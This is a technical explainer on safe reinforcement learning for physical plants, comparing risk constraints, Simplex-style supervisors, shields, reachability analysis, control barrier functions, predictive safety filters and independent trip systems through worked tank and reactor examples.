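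A constraint can limit tail risk by capping conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs (for example, the worst 10%), instead of the average cost of all runs. Suppose 90 out of 100 runs have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 200 each. The average is 20, within a budget of 25, but the CVaR for the worst 10% is 200. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses CVaR to find policies that standard evaluations would pass as safe.

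Limiting the average over the worst 10% of runs helps much less with explosions, which either happen (1) or do not (0). If a fraction p of runs explode, and p is below 10%, that average is p/0.1. Capping it at 0.01 requires p to be at most 0.001. The tail constraint is then equivalent to a limit on the average over all runs that is ten times as strict, and it allows one explosion in 1,000 runs.

Rare accidents also leave little to learn from. If one run in 10,000 explodes and each update uses 1,000 runs, about 90% of updates contain no explosion. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual estimators for tail constraints break down when violations are rare. Its alternative stays stable where cost accumulates over many steps, but an explosion incurs its cost all at once. Sootla and colleagues tested a CVaR constraint and found that a significant number of runs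 could still exceed the limit.

Sootla and colleagues' method gives the policy the remaining safety budget for the current run as an extra input. Once that budget falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal task cost at every step. In theory, an infinite penalty would keep every run within the budget. They had to use a finite one, and very large values made training numerically unstable and produced more violations. All test runs stayed within the budget on a simple pendulum, but a few exceeded it on a Safety Gym navigation task.

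With a budget of zero (d = 0), λ can never fall, because cost is never negative. In the reactor example, λ would pass 1,000 after ten rounds, and the policy would then stay at the cooler setting for good. By then there would have been about 100 runaways.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies on 11 simulated tasks with a safety-cost budget of zero, while an adversary pushed the robots towards failure. PPO with the Lagrangian method had average costs between 0.25 and 153. Their own method, which caps the learned value of an action according to how safe the policy is expected to remain, never averaged more than 0.03.

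An average of 0.03 is close to zero, but if each violation counts as 1, it can mean three bad runs in 100. Each policy had 300 test runs, and even 300 clean runs would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Rao and colleagues prove that their method ends up safe when it stores its values in a finite table, but they acknowledge that the proof does not apply to neural networks. The method also needs a continuous measure of how close the plant is to failure, which an alarm alone does not provide.

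### Learning about a hazard without causing it

All these constraints are weak early in training because a policy that learns about hazards only from the cost signal has to trigger that signal before it can learn what triggers it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training. Training in a simulator avoids real accidents, but it requires a model of the hazard, which this approach was meant to avoid.

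Engineers can reduce the problem by penalizing the policy for a warning sign. If a runaway starts at 120 °C, they can penalize every minute above 90 °C. Those minutes do no damage and occur often enough to learn from, so the algorithm can estimate their average penalty far more easily than a rate of explosions. This protects the reactor only if every runaway passes through 90 °C slowly enough for the cooling to stop it. To know that, the engineers need to know something about how the reactor heats up and how fast the cooling works, though far less than they would need for planning.

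## The case for an outside supervisor that blocks unsafe actions

Engineers who know how fast a reactor can heat up and how fast its cooling works can use that knowledge to set a penalty, but they can also build it into a separate supervisor that checks every action and blocks any that could lead to a runaway. Advocates hold that safety should not depend on what the policy has learned, and that the plant should stay out of danger even if the policy is untrained, poorly rewarded or broken.

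### From factory upgrades to learned policies

The idea began as a way to update industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant with a small change to the process. The factory never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had shut the process down.

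Critical systems often ran the same software on several computers and used the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the output never changes, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a new, complex, unverified controller with a simple, trusted one. A monitor watches the plant and hands control to the trusted controller if the new one is about to take the plant into an unsafe state. In a demonstration, audience members rewrote a personal computer's control software while it balanced an inverted pendulum, and their changes could improve the control but not degrade it, even when they inserted any bugs they liked.

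Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add or change items, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

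A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex checks only whether the trusted controller could still handle the state that the command leads to. The Boeing 777 similarly paired a new normal flight controller with a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says the 777 should fly within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

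The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

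Engineers have since used neural networks and RL policies as the unverified controller (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor also returns control to the learned policy once the plant is safe and stable. In a variant called Neural Simplex, the trusted controller can send limited information to the unverified one to reduce unnecessary takeovers, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

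### Failure sets, safe sets and backup controllers

The failure set F contains the states that the plant must never reach, such as an overfull tank. A plant outside F is still unsafe if it can no longer avoid entering F. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but needs about 125 metres to stop even with hard braking.

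A safe set Ω leaves out such hopeless states as well as the failures themselves. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it by two conditions:

> Ω and F have no state in common
>
> for every state s in Ω, some action a keeps f(s, a, d) in Ω for every disturbance d in D

Here f is the system model and D is the range of disturbances the engineers allow for. The second condition makes Ω a robustly controlled-invariant set, meaning the right actions can keep the plant inside it forever.

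Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, a robot in an otherwise static room is safe as long as it never moves, though Hsu and colleagues note that customers might not want such a robot. The largest safe set gives the policy the most freedom, but for most robots it is too hard to compute exactly, so engineers find a smaller one.

Many of these methods start from a backup controller, a simple controller that takes over when the supervisor rejects an action. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) require this controller to be able to hold the plant indefinitely in some small set of states, and to bring it there from nearby states within a fixed time without a failure on the way. For a car, the small set could be standing still in a safe place, which the backup controller could reach by braking. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but it can circle in clear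 airspace.

### A worked example: the overflowing tank

Suppose a tank must stay at or below 100 cm. Its net inflow q is the number of centimetres that the pumps and drains add per minute. The controller sets q once a minute and can cut it by at most 2 from one minute to the next. It can make q negative, which drains the tank. Disturbances add up to 1 cm a minute. The level h therefore changes as follows:

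> next level = h + q + d, with d between 0 and 1

The backup controller cuts q by 2 every minute until the level can no longer rise. At a level of 88 cm with q = 6, the policy proposes to hold q at 6. The supervisor checks the proposal in three steps:

1. It computes the worst case after one minute of the proposed action: 88 + 6 + 1 = 95 cm.
2. It computes what would happen if the backup controller then took over, with the worst disturbance every minute. As q falls to 4, 2, 0 and −2, the level goes to 100, 103, 104 and 103 cm.
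3. The peak of 104 cm is over the limit, so the supervisor blocks the action.

A plain alarm at 95 cm would act too late. The policy would hold q at 6, the level could reach 95 cm a minute later, and it would then peak at 104 cm even with the fastest closing.

Lowering the alarm threshold helps, but it causes unnecessary interruptions. At q = 6, the level can rise 7 cm before the next reading and another 9 cm while the valve closes, so the alarm would have to act on any reading above 84 cm. It would then also interrupt a tank filling at only 2 cm a minute, which the supervisor would not interrupt until the reading passed 96 cm.

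The supervisor does better because it takes both the level and the inflow into account. The table shows the highest level from which the backup controller can still prevent an overflow:

| Current q (cm per minute) | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99 cm |
| 4 | 96 cm |
| 6 | 91 cm |
| 8 | 84 cm |

These limits are the edge of the safe set, and they depend on the backup controller. If that controller cut q by only 1 each minute, the limit at q = 6 would drop from 91 to 79 cm.

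The supervisor may also block actions that would have done no harm. Without any disturbance, holding q at 6 for one more minute and then closing the valve would have led to a peak of exactly 100 cm. Krasowski and colleagues accept this kind of error as long as the check never approves an unsafe action. Kim and colleagues point out another source of needless blocking. The check tests whether the backup controller could keep the plant safe, so it can block an action even when the policy would have kept the plant safe by itself.

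Needless interventions can undermine safety if people respond by switching the supervisor off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The developers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and designed the system to intervene only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In their requirements, they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

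*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a 100-litre tank with a random outflow. Its supervisor keeps the tank from becoming full or empty, and also prevents the controller from moving the valve again too soon after the last change.

### Why failure never comes

The argument for the supervisor is a proof by induction:

1. The plant starts in the safe set Ω.
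2. Whenever the plant is in Ω, at least one action is sure to keep it there for another step, by the definition of Ω. The supervisor lets only such actions through, so the plant is still in Ω at the next step.
3. The plant therefore stays in Ω at every step. Since Ω contains no failures, the plant never fails.

A supervisor with a backup controller does not need a list of all the states in Ω. It approves an action only after checking that the backup controller could keep the plant safe afterwards, so if the next proposal fails the check, the supervisor can still switch to the backup controller. In the tank, closing the valve at 88 cm leads to a peak of 97 cm, so the supervisor can safely close it when it blocks the policy's action.

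Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal supervisor keeps the plant in the safe set no matter what sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces. Random exploration or a badly designed reward can therefore make the tank run poorly, but cannot make it overflow. The guarantee also covers every individual run, unlike a budget on expected cost.

Commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this for a learned policy by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. With an outside supervisor, engineers can instead verify a separate, simpler component by mathematical analysis. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the policy. They add that engineers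 still need some confidence in the policy itself.

Hsu and colleagues note that engineers can also design the supervisor without knowing what task the policy will perform, so the same tank supervisor could serve a policy that saves energy and one that maximises output.

### Three ways to intervene

When the supervisor finds an action unsafe, it needs a rule for what to do instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three rules. All of them use a safety function φ, where φ(s, a) = 1 if the supervisor has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

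Action replacement substitutes another action that does not have to resemble the original:

> executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The function ψ supplies the replacement action, which can be the backup controller's action or a random choice from the verified actions. Using the backup controller is the easiest option to run quickly, because the supervisor only has to check the policy's proposed action and keep one alternative ready. In the tank, the backup controller sets q to 4.

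Action projection chooses the verified action closest to the proposed one:

> executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

Projection changes the policy's action as little as possible, but the supervisor has to solve an optimisation problem at each step. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the options are unrelated. In the tank, projection sets q to 5, the highest value that passes the check.

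Action masking works before the policy chooses, by offering it only verified actions. For a policy π that assigns a probability to each of a finite number of actions, the masked probabilities are:

> π_mask(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′ | s)

The sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose the tank policy gives probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% to q = 4, 5 and 6. Masking removes q = 6 and scales the others up to 25% and 75%. If q can take any value, the policy may choose anything from 4 to 5. Masking requires the supervisor to find a reasonably large set of safe actions at every step, because a policy with only one or two options has little to learn from.

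The table compares the results in the tank, assuming the worst disturbance every minute and the fastest closing after the first minute.

| Intervention | q for the next minute | Predicted levels (cm) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 95, 100, 103, 104 | 104 cm |
| Replacement | 4 | 93, 96, 97, 96 | 97 cm |
| Projection | 5 | 94, 98, 100, 100 | 100 cm |
| Masking | policy's choice from 4 to 5 | depends on the choice | 97 to 100 cm |

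Projection stays closer to the policy's chosen action than replacement does, but it leaves no margin. If the model is right, a peak of exactly 100 cm is as safe as one of 97 cm, but even a slight model error may make the extra 3 cm matter.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced supervisors of this kind to RL under the name "shields". The paper proposed placing a shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions, which amounts to masking, or after the learner, where it corrects unsafe choices. In both positions, the shield operates during and after training.

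### What the guarantee depends on

The proof covers only the failures that the engineers put in the failure set, so a supervisor, like a reward function, gives no protection against a hazard they forgot. The supervisor also needs accurate readings, as the policy does. The F-16 system therefore monitors the equipment it relies on and must not start a recovery when it detects a failure. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

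The supervisor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the trusted controller, the plant loses that protection.

The most demanding condition is that the model must be accurate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real plant deviates from it significantly. If disturbances in the tank can add 2 cm a minute instead of 1, the level after projection to q = 5 could go to 95, 100, 103 and 104 cm, and the tank would overflow even though the supervisor had approved the action.

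Advocates reply that all engineering guarantees have conditions. The guarantee for a supervisor is that a specified kind of failure will not occur under stated operating conditions, and Hsu and colleagues reject the objection that this is a promise of "absolute safety".

They can also point out that the supervisor's model may be much cruder than a planner's. The tank supervisor's model must include how inflow changes the level, how fast the controller can cut the inflow, and how large the disturbances can be, but not what the liquid is for or how to run the tank profitably. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a coarse model is enough for looking ahead as long as it is conservative, meaning it allows for everything the real plant might do.

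Engineers who are unsure how large the disturbances are can assume larger ones, but this leaves the policy fewer actions to choose from. With a bound of 2 cm, the only action that passes the check at 88 cm and q = 6 is to cut q to 4. At the extreme, a model in which any state can follow any other is never wrong, but if one of those states is a failure, no action passes the check.

A useful supervisor therefore needs a model broad enough to cover the plant's real behaviour but narrow enough to leave some actions available. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that provably safe RL is "not applicable" when engineers have no conformant model of the safety-relevant dynamics, and that only methods without hard guarantees then remain.

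## Four ways to work out which actions are safe

Once engineers have a model that covers the plant's behaviour, they still have to turn it into a check that runs before every action. For the overflowing tank, one backup controller and a few additions were enough. Plants with more variables, or rules about more than one limit, need a more systematic method.

Four common methods differ mainly in when they determine what is safe. Shields and reachability analysis work out the safe states in advance. A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula that the supervisor evaluates at every step. A predictive safety filter searches for a path to safety before each action, without ever working out the whole safe set.

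### Shields: solving a game against the environment

Shields suit plants that engineers can describe with a finite number of states. They can also enforce rules about timing and order. Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields to RL, used a 100-litre hot-water tank as their example. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield in four steps:

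1. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every second" and X means "one second later". Half of the wear rule reads G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)). If the valve is closed now and open in one second, it must still be open in two and three seconds. A program turns the rules into an automaton, which keeps track of how recently the valve moved.
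2. They write a finite abstraction of the plant, which lists how the water level can change under each valve setting.
3. They combine the two into a game. Each second, the environment picks any change that the abstraction allows, and the shield then picks a valve setting. The shield loses if a rule is ever broken. This game has 602 states.
4. A program solves the game backwards. It marks the states that break a rule as lost, then adds every state from which the environment can force a loss, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to one of the remaining states.

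Suppose the valve is closed at 94 litres and the policy's next action is to open it. The level could rise to 96, 98 and then 100 litres before the valve may close again, and reaching 100 breaks the rule. The states with 98 litres and one more compulsory second, and with 96 litres and two more, are therefore lost. The shield must stop the valve from opening at 94 litres. At 93 litres the level can reach 99 at most, so the shield allows the valve to open.

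Computing this shield took less than a second, and each later check only looks up the current state. The guarantee is absolute within the abstraction. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation, so it is as permissive as possible.

The main weakness is how quickly the number of states grows. Two such tanks with a shared rule could need about 600² = 360,000 states, and three could need over 200 million. Engineers can limit this growth by modelling only the parts of the process that affect safety, which is why shields scale, according to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

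Like any supervisor's model, the abstraction must cover the plant's real behaviour. This abstraction rules out an inflow of 3 litres in one second, so if that happened, the shield would count as winning the game even though the real tank could overflow.

### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to failure, however small the chance. If a pump can jam at any time, the shield may block almost every action. Probabilistic shields instead use a model with probabilities and tolerate a limited risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and allows an action if the best possible behaviour afterwards would keep the chance of a violation below a threshold.

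This shield does not account for risks that the policy has already taken. A policy that takes a 2% risk ten times has an 18% chance of failing at least once, even if each step is acceptable on its own.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a plant receives feedstock A or B with equal probability. Each has a safe recipe and a recipe that always causes an accident. The permitted accident rate is 50%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. A policy that uses the dangerous recipe only for A meets the limit, and so does one that uses it only for B. A shield that never interferes with acceptable policies must allow both. The shield observes only the feedstock that arrived, so it cannot distinguish these policies from one that uses the dangerous recipe for both feedstocks.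 It would therefore also allow that policy, which always causes an accident.

A safe shield must therefore block some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add choices from recorded runs one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

Their largest test was a simulated drone delivery with 87,000 states. Without a shield, a policy that ignored safety had a 91% chance of failure. A classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 16% of the policy's actions. With the limit set at 20%, the new shield allowed 73% of the actions, and the failure rate was 19.7%. The new shield handled about 900 checks per second, compared with 2,200 for the classical one.

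An older heuristic, which blocks actions that raise the risk too much in one step, did better on that test. It allowed 92% of actions and had a failure rate of 14%. But on a power-management problem, its failure rate was 48% even when the limit was 1%, while the new shield stayed within the limit.

### Reachability: computing the margin of safety

Shields need a finite list of states, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works with continuous quantities such as temperature and speed. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in the failure set and positive away from it. It then computes a safety value V(s), the smallest margin the plant will ever have, starting from s, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. States with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set.

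In Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, the value follows a rule that works backwards in time:

> V(s) ← min( ℓ(s), maxₐ min_d V(f(s, a, d)) )

As before, f is the system model and d is the disturbance. The calculation starts with V = ℓ, and each repetition extends it one step further into the future.

The tank from the previous section has a limit of 100 cm. Suppose its level is 91 cm and its net inflow q is 6 cm a minute. The margin is 100 minus the level, so V starts at 9. With the fastest closing (q falls by 2 each minute) and the worst disturbance (1 cm a minute), the level goes to 96, 99, 100 and 99 cm. V therefore falls to 4, 1 and 0 in the first three repetitions and then stays at 0, which puts the tank on the edge of the safe set. If the level started at 92 cm with the same inflow, V would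 end at −1 and the tank would be outside the safe set.

For a plant that changes continuously, the same rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

> min( ℓ(s) − V, ∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_d ∇V · F(s, a, d) ) = 0

F is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V lists how V changes with each state variable. Once a computer has solved the equation, the supervisor accepts any action after which V cannot become negative, and otherwise chooses the action that keeps V highest. It does not restrict the policy until the state reaches the boundary.

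The equation is hard to solve. The standard method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the two-variable tank needs 10,000 values. Six variables need a trillion, or about 8 terabytes, and a quadrotor with 13 variables needs 10²⁶. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that the method usually gives a tight estimate of the safe set, but this exponential growth limits its use on high-dimensional plants.

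### What neural approximations give up

DeepReach and later methods replace the grid with a neural network that takes a state and outputs V. The network is trained until it roughly satisfies the equation at sampled states. According to *ConDR* (2026), the result is exact only in the limit where the error vanishes everywhere. Near the boundary, a small error can turn a negative value into a positive one. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that learned safe sets may therefore include unsafe states, and so are unsuitable for rigorous certification without further checks. ConDR tries to reduce this risk by training the network to overestimate the unsafe region.

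Feng and colleagues measured such errors. On an artificial network with 80 variables and a known exact solution, their method wrongly classed about 2% of the failing states as successful. For a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, the figure was 0.14%. They then used a statistical test to certify that most of the quadrotor's learned safe set had a failure rate of at most 1%, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that the plant never fails.

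Grid solvers also make errors. Feng and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs with each method on a four-variable collision-avoidance problem. The grid solver wrongly predicted safety in 1,569 runs, and the neural method did so in 206.

They also tested a learned supervisor on a simulated racing car. The supervisor received an image of the track with more than 16,000 pixels and a few readings such as speed. Training took about an hour. A planner that was deliberately tuned badly crashed in 56% of runs on the training tracks and 48% on new ones. With the supervisor, it did not crash in 50 runs of 40 seconds each. By the 3/n rule, 50 clean runs are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 6%.

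On a physical model car, the supervised planner completed ten laps without a collision, whereas the unsupervised planner collided three times in its first lap. Computation and communication together took about 50 milliseconds, and the supervisor allowed for this delay by assuming larger disturbances.

Results on hardware are not always this good. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports trials on a seven-joint robot arm carrying a 6.8 kg load. MPC with a safety value function as a constraint had a safety rate of 80%, which would still be too low for a dangerous process. The rate was 40% for a safety filter and 30% for ordinary MPC.

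### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function avoids the grid by describing the safe set with a formula. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. (This h is not the tank level of the earlier example.) The plant may approach the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer:

> dh/dt ≥ −α h(s)

The constant α is positive. If α is 0.1 per minute, h may fall by at most 2 per minute when it is 20, by at most 1 per minute when it is 10, and not at all when it is zero. So a plant that meets this condition at every moment never leaves the safe set.

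To turn the condition into a check on actions, suppose the state changes at a rate F₀(s) + G(s)a, so that the effect of the action a is linear. This holds for many machines. The supervisor then works as follows:

1. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h · F₀(s) + ∇h · G(s)a.
2. The supervisor has measured s, so only a is unknown. If c stands for ∇h · F₀(s) + αh(s) and b for ∇h · G(s), the condition becomes c + b·a ≥ 0.
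3. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the supervisor chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

> minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to c + b·a ≥ 0

This is a form of action projection, described in the previous section. It is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very quickly.

A reactor with a single state variable is simple enough to solve by hand. Its temperature T must not exceed 120 °C. The reaction heats it by 2 °C a minute, and the controller adds a further a °C a minute, which is negative for cooling. The temperature therefore changes at a rate of 2 + a. With h = 120 − T, the rate of change of h is −2 − a, and the condition for α = 0.1 becomes

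> −2 − a ≥ −0.1 (120 − T), or a ≤ 0.1 (120 − T) − 2

At 90 °C, a can be at most 1. If the policy proposes 5, the supervisor minimises (a − 5)² over values up to 1, which gives a = 1. A proposal of 0.5 passes unchanged. At 110 °C the upper limit is −1, so the controller has to cool the reactor. At 120 °C the limit is −2, which exactly cancels the heat of the reaction.

α affects how early the supervisor steps in. With α = 0.5, the limit at 90 °C would be 13, so the supervisor would allow the proposed 5. The reactor could then heat up quickly and have to slow its heating sharply near 120 °C, which leaves less room for errors in the model.

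### Finding a valid barrier

The formula 120 − T works only because the reactor's cooling acts at once and is strong enough to cancel the heat. The corresponding formula for the tank, 100 minus the level, fails. At 90 cm with q = 8, it gives 10, which counts as safe, but even with the fastest closing the level could reach 97 and then 102 cm. A valid barrier function for the tank has to include the inflow. One option is the highest safe level for the current inflow minus the actual level. In this example it gives 84 − 90 = −6, and the negative value means it is already too late to guarantee that the level stays within 100 cm.

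The method's main weakness is that a barrier function can be hard to find. Schoellig and colleagues say that one generally takes less computation to obtain than a reachability solution, but is hard to construct for nonlinear plants and usually covers only part of the largest safe set. An engineer who already has a safety value V can use it as the barrier function, as Feng and colleagues did with the racing car.

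A supervisor with a valid barrier function can also stop the plant before it reaches its goal. If a robot's goal is directly behind a round obstacle and the robot drives straight at it, the quadratic program may remove the forward motion and leave no other motion, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several papers on these unwanted resting points.

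*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test on a real car in which a human driver took the place of the policy. The driver tried to race around an oval track while the supervisor solved a quadratic program using a learned function that combines a barrier with a reachability value. The supervisor changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and slowed the car before bends. The car stayed on the track, even when the driver failed to take a turn properly. The test was small, with one driver and one track, but it shows that the method can handle real tyres and delays.

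The calculation is fast. A related learned filter in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) took less than 5 milliseconds per action.

### Predictive safety filters: keeping an escape plan

A predictive safety filter needs only a small region that engineers know to be safe, like the one a backup controller retreats to. Before each action, it looks for a plan that starts with something close to the policy's proposal and ends in that region. Schoellig and colleagues state the problem in a form much like MPC:

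> minimise ‖a₀ − a_policy‖²
>
> subject to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ), g(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ 0 for k = 0 to n − 1, and sₙ in the safe region

The limits g are the same as in MPC, but the objective contains nothing about the task.

In the tank, the safe region could be any level up to 100 cm with q at −1 or lower, because the level can then no longer rise. Suppose the level is 88 cm, q is 6 and the policy wants to keep it there. With a horizon of four minutes, the filter works as follows:

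1. It searches for four settings of q that end in the safe region even with the worst disturbances, and whose first setting is as close to 6 as possible. It finds 5, 3, 1 and −1, with predicted levels of 94, 98, 100 and 100 cm.
2. It applies q = 5 and stores the other three settings.
3. A minute later, it measures the level and searches again. If it finds a new plan, it applies the first setting and replaces the stored plan.
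4. If it finds none, or runs out of time, it applies the next stored setting, q = 3. By the time the stored plan runs out, the tank is in the safe region, and the filter can hold q at −1.

The filter therefore always has a valid backup plan, provided it found one at the start and the model covers the disturbances. Robust versions tighten the limits in the plan to leave room for model error.

The horizon has to be long enough for a plan to end in the safe region. With only three minutes, even the fastest closing (4, 2, 0) ends with q at 0, which is outside that region. The filter would find no plan, even though the tank is in no danger. A longer horizon fixes this but makes the search slower. For nonlinear plants, the solver may also miss a plan that exists.

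Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation. It simulates one fixed backup controller, much as the tank supervisor did in the previous section, instead of searching for a plan. It may therefore reject an action even when a full search would find a safe plan to follow it.

The safe region at the end of the plan is often the hardest part to supply. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot in changing surroundings has to construct this region while moving. For example, a robot that stops in the path of a forklift may not be safe.

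The closest safe action can also be a poor substitute if the policy has several good options. For example, a driving policy might rate passing an obstacle on the right slightly above passing it on the left. If a wall blocks the right, a filter that stays as close as possible to the first choice may not switch to the left. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) compares filters that consider all the policy's options, looking one or two seconds ahead. One of them solves a separate problem for each option, which multiplies the computation.

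*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests of a fast version of the filter on simulated systems, including a vehicle and a robot arm. A neural network generates a whole sequence of actions, and the filter checks it instead of searching for one itself. The learned policies violated limits in 0.6 to 7% of runs without the filter, and adding it eliminated violations under nominal conditions. Each decision took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds, while solving the full MPC problem took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average. A filter that searches for its own plan would probably take about as long as MPC, because it solves the same kind of problem.

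The first version of this filter was safe, but it also required each new plan to lower the predicted cost, and on the arm only 4.4% of the network's proposals passed. A more tolerant cost test raised this to 97.1%.

### Choosing a method

For a slow plant with a few important variables, such as a tank or a simple reactor, a shield or a grid-based reachability solution is usually the best choice because the computation happens once, the checks are fast, and the guarantee is strong. A predictive filter suits plants with more variables and an obvious safe state to retreat to, as long as the computer can find a plan in time. Barrier functions are a good option for fast machines when engineers know the physics well enough to write down a valid h.

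Neural reachability can handle much larger problems, but it relies on test results instead of a proof. On a dangerous process, it would need a separate check, such as a simulated retreat to a known safe state. The timings in the table come from different plants and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Model needed | State dimension handled | Online cost | Strength of guarantee |
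|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | Finite abstraction that includes everything the plant might do | Finite states; 87,000 in the largest test here | Table look-up, about 0.5 ms | Absolute within the abstraction |
| Probabilistic shield | Finite model with correct probabilities or bounds on them | Same as above | About 0.5 to 1.5 ms | Limit on failure probability, but only for some designs |
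| Reachability on a grid | Equations and disturbance bounds | About five or six variables | Look-up of V | Worst-case, apart from grid errors |
| Neural reachability | Equations or a simulator, with disturbance bounds | 80 variables, or camera-like images | One or more network evaluations | Statistical at best without further verification |
| Control barrier function | Equations and a valid h | No fixed limit, but h is harder to find as dimension grows | Small quadratic program, a few ms or less | Worst-case if h is valid and covers the disturbances |
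| Predictive safety filter | Equations, error bounds and a final safe region | No grid; limited by the solver | Full search, tens of ms; checking a proposed plan, under 1 ms | Worst-case if a first plan exists and the error bounds hold |

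## The case for keeping plant protection independent of the AI

Every supervisor in the previous section has to predict what the plant will do next. Chemical plants have long relied on simpler protection, such as a float switch that shuts the inlet when a tank is nearly full. Many process engineers would accept a learned policy only as one layer among several, with these devices still in place. In their view, the protection should share no parts with the policy and work even if every action the policy chooses is wrong.

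### Layers of protection

The ordinary control system keeps temperatures, flows and levels near their targets. In a large plant it usually runs on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers that reads the sensors and moves the valves. If a reading drifts too far, an alarm alerts an operator. Interlocks are fixed rules that block or force an action. For example, one may keep a heater from starting while its tank is empty. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts equipment down (a "trip") when a reading crosses a limit. Mechanical devices such as relief valves are the last layer of protection.

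A learned policy goes into the first layer, where it does the work of an operator or a conventional controller.

Engineers can set a trip with very little knowledge of the plant. Take the tank from the earlier sections, whose level must not rise above 100 cm. At an inflow of 6 cm a minute, an alarm that relied on the controller's slow valve had to act on any reading above 84 cm. Suppose the tank also has a separate level switch and shutoff valve that together block all inflow within 10 seconds, while the drains stay open. If the level can never rise faster than 9 cm a minute, it rises at most 1.5 cm in that time, so engineers can set the trip at 98 cm. They need to know only the fastest possible filling rate and the closing time.

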